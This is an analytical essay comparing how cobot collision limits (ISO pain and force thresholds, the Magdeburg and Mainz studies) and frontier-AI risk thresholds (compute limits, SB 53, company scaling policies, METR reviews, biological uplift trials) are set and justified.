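In the fitted results, the force ratio averaged 1.8 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. A factor of two is a reasonable average, but it is too generous for the trunk and too strict for the fingers. The ratio was below two at 14 of the 25 points outside the head and face, for which ISO gives no multiplier. For force, these measurements don't support DGUV's view that the factor is conservative.

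For the 10 kg robot that bumps into a chest, replacing ISO's 280 N limit with the 110 N measured at the breastbone cuts the permitted speed from 0.63 m/s to about 0.25 m/s.

Peak pressure gave a higher average ratio of 2.8, with a range from 1.4 to 5.6, so a factor of two looks cautious for pressure. However, these ratios depend on the control group's disputed clamping pressures. When Behrens and Pliske used the Mainz clamping pressures instead, the ratio fell below one at 19 of 29 points. That would mean a quick blow hurts at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze at those points, which contradicts the force results and earlier research. This is evidence against the Mainz figures, but it isn't conclusive, because a Magdeburg method that underestimated every pressure would give the same result.

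Impact pressures are difficult to measure. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, put a pressure film on their pendulum but discarded the readings because the film did not cover the whole surface and was probably too slow to record the peak pressure. The Magdeburg researchers also measured impact pressures with a film, which took about 2,000 readings a second.

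The 2024 trial did produce usable forces. It tested 37 men at the shoulder muscle and thigh with two aluminium shapes, a wedge with a rounded edge and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. Roland Behrens of Fraunhofer IFF co-authored it, so it is not an independent check on Magdeburg. Its method differed importantly, though, because the volunteers were not strapped in place and the arm or leg could move away, as it would in most real collisions.

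The trial's third quartile at the shoulder muscle was 168 N with the wedge and 272 N with the cylinder, both between Magdeburg's fitted value of 115 N and ISO's limit of 300 N. At the thigh, the third quartiles were 255 N and 311 N, again between Magdeburg's 204 N and ISO's 440 N. These results suggest that ISO's limits allow pain and that Magdeburg's may be stricter than necessary for a free limb.

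Han and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Magdeburg's to the straps and to differences in contact area, and suggest that the all-male group and the impactor's material also contributed. The starting speed may have mattered too. Their first blow came at 0.8 m/s, nearly two thirds of the Magdeburg pendulum's top speed, so they could only guess at the thresholds of people who felt pain at that first blow.

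Dividing these impact forces by the clamping forces from the 2022 Korean trial gives ratios of 2.8 to 4.6, well above Magdeburg's ratios of about 1.3 for the same two body parts. The Korean figures come from different men and different contact shapes, so they are a rough guide at best. But they suggest that the ratio depends on the body part, what hits it and whether the limb can move, and a single multiplier accounts for none of these.

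## Pain or injury: the dispute over the endpoint and the 2025 revision

The Magdeburg and Korean results suggest that ISO should lower many of its limits if it wants them to prevent pain, but the same results might justify keeping those limits if it only wants to prevent injury. A safety body cannot decide between these aims by measuring pain more accurately.

ISO's committee seems to have moved the limits from the onset of injury to the onset of pain while drafting the 2016 specification, according to Owen-Hill (2019) in *How Safety Levels Are Decided for Cobots*, an article on Robotiq's blog. This would help explain why the published version mixes pain-based pressure limits with injury-based force limits.

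### The case for pain

An experimenter measuring someone's pain threshold can stop when the person feels pain, but finding the load that causes a bruise requires bruising them. This is the main reason data on mild injuries are scarce, and it makes pain a more practical endpoint regardless of which harm matters more.

A pain limit also prevents injury, as long as pain comes first. The evidence that it does is fairly good. Park and colleagues photographed the skin after each of 4,050 presses on 90 men, and a dermatologist examined the pictures. Most of the changes were dents and reddening, which usually faded within minutes or hours. Three men had scratches, and nobody reported a mark that lasted until the next day. The 90 men had stopped at moderate pain, later than the Mainz volunteers, so the test was fairly demanding. But bruises can take hours to appear, and the researchers took the photographs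 straight after each press, so they may have missed some.

The Magdeburg team saw no injuries among its 112 volunteers, not even slight skin damage, and none of them noticed lasting tenderness. The Mainz bruises appeared only after repeated presses. Together the results support the claim that pain comes before injury in any one person. But people in all three trials stopped at their own threshold, so none of the trials tested how a shared limit would affect the most sensitive people.

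Owen-Hill also argues from the general safety principle that risk should be as low as reasonably achievable. If a robot can do its job without hurting anyone, it should. But what is reasonable depends partly on cost, so the principle favours a pain limit only where a robot slowed to meet that limit is still worth using.

### The manufacturers' objection

Esben Østergaard of the cobot maker Universal Robots told a Robotiq user conference in 2018 that the limits were "super-conservative, bordering on the ridiculous". Owen-Hill, who reports the remark, says Østergaard was objecting to the use of pain onset. At the same conference, Jeff Burnstein of the US automation trade association A3 said a supposedly safe cobot had almost broken his hand.

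Pain is subjective, which is one complaint about using it as the endpoint, but this matters less than it sounds. People whom the Mainz team retested a week later signalled pain at nearly the same force as before. The harder problem is that people differ in how much force it takes to hurt them, and also in how easily they bruise.

The complaint about speed is stronger. In the spring model that ISO uses, the permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so tripling the limit triples the permitted speed. The Magdeburg pain threshold for an impact to the breastbone, 110 N, limits a 10 kg robot to about 0.25 m/s. At that speed, moving a part half a metre takes two seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds under a 330 N limit. A robot may repeat this movement thousands of times a day.

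The Magdeburg researchers shared this worry from the start. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, February 2016) reported that pain onset was not seen as a suitable threshold because it would make robots slow and less useful. To fit ISO's existing rules, the team nevertheless measured pain onset and proposed limits based on it. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the researchers still expect such limits to make cobots slow, and ask whether they are too conservative to justify the lost productivity.

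Some of the burden on companies comes from the testing procedure rather than the limits themselves. Roland Behrens, who led the Magdeburg project, told Demaitre that a manufacturer could not check a robot against the limits until its workplace was almost finished, and had to check again after changing the robot's program. A company might therefore learn very late that its robot was too slow to be profitable. Higher limits would make that less likely, and so would a reliable way to predict contact forces at the design stage, which Behrens wanted to develop.

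A strict limit on contact doesn't rule out fast robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, expect that companies needing higher speeds will often do better with fences or with sensors that keep the robot at a distance from people. These cost money and take up floor space, but they prevent the robot from hitting anyone.

### If bruises begin at three times the load

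The best argument for an injury limit is the apparently wide gap between pain and injury. *A Statistical Model* cites three studies, by Desmoulin and Anderson (2011) and by Behrens and Elkmann (2014 and 2021), which suggest that bruising or swelling from blunt contact begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. It calls these findings initial and gives no sample sizes, so the factor of three is a rough guide. The Magdeburg researchers thought the gap large enough to warrant a wider discussion about using injury onset in future standards.

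An injury limit could be three times as high as a pain limit only if both limits use the same percentile. A safety body might accept a limit at the 75th percentile of pain onset, where three quarters of people feel slight pain, but at the same percentile of injury onset, three quarters would have a bruise.

If everyone bruised at exactly three times the force at which they first feel pain, a force at the proposed pain limit of 100 N for blunt clamping of the shoulder muscle would bruise anyone whose pain threshold is below 33 N. According to the Magdeburg curve for this type of contact, that is about 20% of women and 7% of men, or about one worker in ten in a workforce that is 70% male. An injury limit meant to spare nine workers in ten would therefore also be about 100 N.

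Under the same assumption, a clamping force of 150 N, ISO's existing limit for the upper arm, would bruise more than a quarter of that workforce. These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on the lower end of a fitted curve, where there are few readings, and nobody has shown that the ratio is the same for everyone. But they show that switching from pain to injury need not raise a limit if the people setting it want to protect most workers from the injury.

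ISO's impact limits for the breastbone, belly, shoulder and thigh are two to nearly three times the loads at which three quarters of the Magdeburg volunteers had felt pain. If bruising begins at about three times the pain threshold, the force limits for these body parts are already close to injury limits. Østergaard's objection applies better to the pressure limits and to the fingers. ISO's limit for an impact to the fingertip is 280 N, well below the 410 N measured in Magdeburg.

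### Measuring damage instead of pain

In work published in 2012, the roboticist Sami Haddadin and colleagues proposed setting limits based on how a robot's mass, speed and shape affect the injury a collision causes, rather than on people's reports of pain. They dropped weights with differently shaped tips onto samples of pig tissue and graded the resulting injuries in medical terms. The results gave a maximum safe speed for each combination of shape and mass. While the robot is moving, its controller calculates the effective mass at the point that might hit someone, looks up the safe speed for that mass and shape, and slows the robot if necessary.

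This approach has practical appeal because engineers know a tool's shape and can calculate its effective mass and speed, whereas ISO's method also needs an assumed stiffness for the flesh. It also handles sharp and blunt tools separately without a pressure film.

A robot's mass affects the force of some collisions more than others, and a single force limit doesn't show this difference. In the spring model, a 10 kg robot hits a free hand with about 97% of the force of an infinitely heavy robot moving at the same speed, because the hand is light and moves away. If a table traps the hand, force keeps rising with the square root of the robot's mass, so a robot four times as heavy hits with twice the force.

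Dead skin can tear, but it has no circulation and cannot swell or bruise as a living arm does, so it is a poor guide to the mildest injuries. The Magdeburg researchers rejected data from animals and corpses for their own work because such experiments often use loads severe enough to kill.

Zanella and colleagues describe related research on limiting the energy a body part absorbs. Much of the evidence comes from car safety and impact studies, and the thresholds concern irreversible damage. They are useful as an outer safety limit, but engineers can't use them to determine where bruising begins, which they would need to know to set an injury-based limit for cobots.

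### Allowing more when contact is rare

DGUV lets the choice between pain onset and injury onset depend on the collision risk at each workplace, as long as the strain on the person is "low and tolerable". This is sensible in principle, because a worker might accept a small chance of a bruise once in ten years but not a painful bump every morning. DGUV's summary of its requirements doesn't give the level of risk at which an employer may switch from one endpoint to the other.

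Another ISO committee has tried to quantify this idea for all kinds of machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report, sets lower limits for contacts that should stay below the pain limit however often they happen, and higher limits for contacts that can happen to the same person at most once a day. For impacts under the higher limits, the draft allows a greater risk of slight injuries such as minor bruises.

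| Contact | How often | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Any frequency | 44 | 56 |
| Impact | At most once a day | 120 | 150 |
| Clamping | Any frequency | 22 | 28 |
| Clamping | At most once a day | 43 | 54 |

The limits apply to the whole body up to the shoulders, and the draft tells designers to prevent contact with anything higher. These limits are much stricter than the robot limits. Even the higher set allows a machine to clamp a belly with only 43 N, compared with 110 N under the robot standard.

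Much of the difference comes from an assumption about contact area. Each force limit in the draft is roughly the pressure limit multiplied by 0.8 cm², the smallest area the draft considers. The force limits therefore suit a contact the size of a shirt button, and they do not rise when a designer fits a broad, soft pad. For a large pad, 43 N may be lower than necessary. In Magdeburg, a quarter of the volunteers felt no pain at the belly until a foam disc pressed with more than 63 N.

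"At most once a day" is also a generous definition of "rare". Someone who works 220 days a year could have 220 painful contacts, and the machine would still comply. BGIA, by contrast, had treated any collision as undesired.

The draft was meant to be a full standard when it was circulating in 2018 (ISO, 2018). By July 2025, when members began voting on it, it had become a technical report, which carries less weight. ISO then referred it back to the committee, with the stage ending in February 2026.

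### What changed in 2025

ISO published a new edition of its main standard for robot workplaces, ISO 10218-2, in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition includes most of the requirements of the 2016 specification on cobots, so companies no longer have to combine two documents.

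Zanella and colleagues report that the limit values did not change, and Hartmann and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the old and new texts clause by clause. So the provisional limits of 2016 became part of a full standard without the better data the committee had been waiting for.

The committee also did not replace any of the limits with Magdeburg's figures, although Behrens and Pliske had published them more than five years earlier. DGUV says it has submitted the results to the relevant standards committees, which will take them into account in the next revision. It doesn't explain why the 2025 revision did not use them. The disagreement between the Mainz and Magdeburg pressure values may have made the committee cautious, but that is a guess.

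The table of limits is now in Annex M, which ISO labels "informative", as it did the 2016 annex, but the binding text around it has become stricter. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a binding clause on power and force limiting refers to the annex, and that another new clause requires companies to measure force and pressure during contact. The instruction handbook for a cobot workplace must also give the limits, contact areas and effective masses. A company that wanted to use higher limits would probably have to justify them, since the standard contains no other table.

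The European Commission listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by the committee member Matthias Umbreit. Since then, EU law has presumed that a robot workplace built to the standard meets the safety requirements it covers. According to the Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), this presumption comes from complying with the binding clauses. The standard is voluntary, so companies can still meet the law another way if they can show that it is safe.

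People who explain the new standard still disagree about whether its limits prevent pain or injury. Hartmann and colleagues describe the original table as one of "pain thresholds", while Umbreit writes that the limits make sure contact "does not result in injuries"; each description fits part of the table.

### A separate project for the numbers

ISO has moved the work on better limits into a separate project, ISO 15066-1. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the start date as 23 June 2025, four months after ISO published the new standard. The project covers "biomechanical thresholds and data" and belongs to a working group that deals only with such data and with methods for checking robots against them. DIN lists the project as the successor to the 2016 specification. Its label, AWI ("approved work item"), means that ISO has accepted the project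 but the committee has not yet agreed on a draft.

The 2016 specification is still on sale. According to ISO's catalogue, the committee reviewed and confirmed it in 2022, and it is now marked "to be revised".

Separating the limits from the rest of the standard should make them easier to update, because the committee could revise them without first agreeing on cybersecurity or emergency stops. But the project's title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", which is also the subject of the draft for machines in general. Unless the two committees coordinate, engineers could have two official limits for the same contact.

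### What accident records can show

Accident records might show whether the limits are too strict or too loose. If cobots regularly bruised people while staying within the limits, the limits would be too loose for an endpoint that excludes injury. Years of contact at the limit without any marks could justify raising the limits.

Official statistics are badly suited to this because they mostly count injuries that need treatment or time off work. The dispute is about slight pain and small bruises, which few people would report. The statistics would also leave out near misses like the one in Burnstein's story, where a hand almost broke. A low number of serious injuries would suggest that cobots rarely maim people, but we could not use it to decide whether the belly limit should be 60 N or 110 N.

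A useful record would also need the force, the contact area and the body part for each contact, including the harmless ones. Without these details, nobody could rule out that a serious injury happened only because someone set up the robot wrongly, or that no injuries were recorded only because the robots ran far below their limits or never touched anyone.

Even with good records, evidence would take time to build up. If a contact at the limit bruises someone with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no bruises in $n$ such contacts is $(1-p)^n$. After 300 contacts without a bruise, we could be about 95% confident that $p$ is below 1%. A factory with one contact a month close to the limit would take 25 years to reach 300. If 100 such factories pooled their records, they could reach it in three months, but only if they recorded contacts that hurt nobody.

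Some evidence suggests that companies hesitate to use cobots, but it doesn't show that the limits are too strict. On 10 June 2026 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) announced that it would write practical guidance on working with cobots, together with the trade body Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. HSE's chief scientific adviser, Andrew Curran, says in *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026) that health and safety law is no barrier to using cobots but that "there is a fear of non-compliance, which is limiting adoption". Clear guidance can help companies that don't know how to prove their robots are safe, but not those whose robots are too slow at the permitted force. The announcement doesn't include the number of companies with each problem.

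### From the first table to the next

BGIA published the first table of limits in October 2009, and ISO's specification followed in February 2016. The full standard came out in February 2025, more than 15 years after the first table, and kept all the 2016 values. ISO started the project to replace them four months later.

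## How AI companies and laws set thresholds now

ISO has kept its 2016 robot limits for a decade while waiting for better measurements. AI developers change their thresholds far more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had nine versions since September 2023, and most of the revisions altered at least one threshold. The reasons in the changelog are mainly unclear wording or a new view of which threats matter, and none is a new measurement of harm.

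### Training compute in law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach the EU's figure in about a month and the states' figure in nine or ten months.

The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies had to notify the government before developing a model above that size. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what they found when they tried to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the figure. Companies whose models exceed the EU's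 lower figure have heavier duties, including evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

Neither threshold seems to come from a study of how harm increases with compute. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The EU set its threshold just below the largest models of the day, and the US set its just above them. Such thresholds are reasonable as a first filter, but they become outdated quickly because developers keep training larger models and getting more ability out of each operation.

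### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

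SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used two thresholds, "mass casualties" and $500 million of damage. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, though the governor later negotiated amendments. No experiment could have shown whether 50 or 100 was correct. Legislators were deciding which disasters deserve special rules, and round numbers are normal for such decisions.

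A full risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood. SB 53 gives a number for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so two lawyers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths qualifies. The law requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but it does not ban models that pose a foreseeable and material risk of that severity. Company frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

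OpenAI and Anthropic describe much larger disasters than California's SB 53 does. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as an existential threat, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall well below the harm either company describes.

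### Acceptable risk in the EU code

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must define tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin, and must not go ahead if it isn't.

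The code does not give a probability or a number of deaths at which risk becomes unacceptable. The Act is no more exact. Koessler and colleagues quote its requirement that safety measures be "proportionate to the risks".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code's outline, with a section on accepting systemic risk and tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. On publishing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that its existing safety framework remained the foundation. Acceptable risk under the code therefore depends largely on what each company has already decided.

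### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one covers models that can replace a scarce expert, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic suggests judging this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't shift as newer models become normal.

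OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A model's capabilities trigger these requirements, but OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient by judging how likely severe harm is in practice with them in place.

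Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. Its threshold for cyberattacks, as Anterola and colleagues reproduced it, applies when a model provides "sufficient uplift". Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it introduced "tracked" capability levels in some domains.

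All three companies use a word such as "significantly" or "sufficient" where a robot standard would have a number, but they disagree about which harms need a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's current policy does not. The blog review *Anthropic Risk Report* calls this odd. It acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but says Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

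| Threshold | Key figure or phrase | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Judgement, apparently based on the size of models in 2023 |
| SB 53, compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same figure as the 2023 executive order |
| SB 53, harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Judgement |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable risk with a safety margin | Each company's judgement |
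| Anthropic, weapons | "significantly help" | Judgement about threat scenarios |
| Anthropic, automated research | Double the rate of progress | Judgement, checked by measurement and a model |
| OpenAI, High | "sufficiently minimized" | Judgement, informed by threat models |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "sufficient uplift" | Judgement, informed by tests |

None of these thresholds seems to come from a comparison with another industry, although regulators elsewhere often choose their limits that way.

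### How Anthropic rewrote one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most numerical of the company thresholds. It is meant to catch the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that the acceleration feeds on itself. The company's changelog, together with Anthropic's page on the policy, gives an unusually full record of how the wording changed:

- In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.
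- In March 2025 it split this in two: fully automating entry-level research, and causing "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of scaling.
- In February 2026 it described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
- In April 2026 it clarified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers.
- In July 2026 it ruled out a further reading. If AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level, the threshold would not be met.

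Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company made the July change because a level trend might continue without runaway acceleration. This reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, but the change also made it harder to reach only a few months before Anthropic concluded it had reached the threshold. A company could lose track of research done by its own models even if overall progress stayed level.

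Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold yearly gain, from three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient. Double the rate would therefore be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. For an acceleration factor $f$, the yearly gain is

$$G = 9^{f}.$$

The company can measure recent progress, but it needs a model to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The choice of two rather than 1.5 or three is a judgement.

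In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration factor of less than two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain instead of 81-fold. That difference is almost certainly smaller than the uncertainty about how fast research would have gone without AI.

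In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded instead, from METR's public findings, that they had. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

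On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

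Acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence arrives late, and a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. The robot limits didn't have this problem because people's pain thresholds don't change while a committee deliberates. But outsiders can't check a forecast they aren't allowed to see, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic has in mind or specify how much acceleration it expects.

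### Starting from risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model of the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to a harm, such as deaths from a biological attack. The capability threshold would be the level of ability at which the modeled risk becomes unacceptable. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on this threshold, because it is easier to test against than a level of risk.

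Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. If $n$ groups attempt an attack each year, and the model raises each group's chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the rule is roughly

$$n(p_1 - p_0) \le 0.001.$$

If five groups each start with a one in 10,000 chance, the model may at most triple each group's chance. With 50 groups, it may raise each group's chance by at most a fifth, and with only one group, it may multiply that group's chance by at most 11. The capability threshold depends heavily on the number of groups, which intelligence agencies may be able to estimate but an AI company probably can't.

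The proposal would let a regulator compare a cyber threshold with a biological one if both refer to expected deaths or damage. A company that commits to a limit in advance will find it harder to decide, just before a profitable release, that the risk is acceptable after all. A risk limit also leaves companies free to invent better safeguards, since it doesn't prescribe particular ones.

Koessler and colleagues also set out the objections. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare. A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can foresee. A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. People disagree about how to weigh deaths against benefits, though companies already make that choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

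Other industries offer AI regulators limited guidance. UK nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many regulators use the same one-in-a-million figure, perhaps because they copied each other. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, an AI regulator could cite precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000. The acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

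### Is capability easier to measure?

The proposal's obvious weakness is that using an unreliable risk estimate to set a capability threshold doesn't make the estimate any more reliable. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this, and say that risk estimates should inform the threshold without determining it. Making the estimate early doesn't remove the error, but it still helps because outside experts have time to criticise the estimate. There is also less pressure to skew it in a convenient direction, because no particular launch depends on it.

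The claim that capability is much easier to assess than risk was better supported in 2024 than it is now. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has since announced, based on test results and expert opinion, that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in a new model, while its earlier models had reached only High. Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out is cautious, but neither company says how confident it must be to rule out a crossing.

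Capability thresholds remain more practical than risk thresholds because a company can at least test the model. The later trials in biology and damage models in cybersecurity are attempts to fill in some of the missing steps between those tests and harm.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which Ziosi and colleagues published in April 2026, treats both setting risk criteria and deciding when risk is acceptable as unfinished work. It deliberately proposes no solutions, so it does not settle the dispute. It does describe the order used in established risk management: an organisation sets its criteria, analyses the risk, and then compares the two. This supports the first step of the Koessler proposal. Anthropic's repeated rewording seems inconsistent with this order, because the company was revising its criterion while collecting the evidence to compare against it.

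AI companies have moved some way towards the proposal. Anthropic now assesses the overall risk of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and Google DeepMind explicitly decides whether risks are acceptable. But none of the three companies has committed in its framework to a risk threshold, that is, a maximum probability of harm.

### Words or numbers

Developers have a reasonable case for qualitative thresholds. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In 2024 it dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer before a threshold, because the science was not mature enough to justify an exact figure. An unsupported precise number can give false confidence, as ISO's factor of two for impacts did for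 the trunk.

But numbers make it easier to notice when a company falls short. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. The company later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold buffer. It has since replaced the buffer with a duty to show that models are "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which makes a shortfall harder to notice.

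Critics also object that qualitative thresholds give companies too much discretion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, finds the framework's latest version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that one developer's view of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

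The two sides are closer than they seem, because a company could keep a qualitative threshold and still publish in advance which results would count as crossing it, then explain any later change. Anthropic's research threshold comes close to this, and its factor of two let METR say how near the company was to the threshold.

### Conflicts of interest

AI companies write their own thresholds, run many of the tests, and profit if the model goes on sale. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. They also suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor can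 easily steer the result.

Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies counted only the risk they add to what competitors' models already pose, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Anthropic's first policy promised to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, turning the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

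That may be true, but any company could make the same argument. Anthropic has added some checks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks its competitors pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve. Anthropic must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter than its rules for the people who set the thresholds. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The trust must approve the reviewer. External review is required when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

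Independent review has already made a difference. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But a reviewer can persuade the public only with evidence it is free to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

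## Biology: trials of whether AI helps novices

Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone with a basic science degree. Testing this directly would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers instead set a safe task that needs some of the same skills and compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. These *uplift trials* are the closest AI counterpart to the Mainz experiment, which used a small plunger in place of a robot.

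### How an uplift trial works

A careful trial goes roughly like this:

1. Recruit people who resemble the feared user, usually novices, and assign them to two groups at random, so that neither group is likely to start out much more skilled.
2. Give both groups ordinary internet access, which they would have anyway, and give one group an AI model as well.
3. Set everyone the same harmless task, such as growing cells or answering questions about laboratory methods.
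4. Have graders score the results without knowing who had the model.
5. Compare the groups, and work out how much of the difference could be luck.

If $a$ of $n_1$ people succeed with the model and $c$ of $n_0$ succeed without it, the uplift as a ratio is

$$R = \frac{a/n_1}{c/n_0},$$

and an approximate 95% interval runs from $R/k$ to $R \times k$, where

$$k = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{n_0}}\right).$$

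In the earlier example, 30 out of 100 novices succeeded with a model and 20 out of 100 without it. The ratio of 1.5 has an interval from 0.92 to 2.46, so even 200 people aren't enough to rule out that the model made no difference. If only three people succeed with the model and two without it, the ratio is still 1.5, but the interval runs from about 0.26 to 8.8. The Mainz researchers got a force in newtons from every press, whereas an uplift trial may record only whether each volunteer succeeded, so its estimate is very imprecise when few do.

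### OpenAI's early-warning study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. All of them answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Each question concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process.

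The experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more on a ten-point accuracy scale than those without it, and the students 0.25 points more. Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each one. With 50 comparisons, for example, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 times, instead of the usual once in 20. OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

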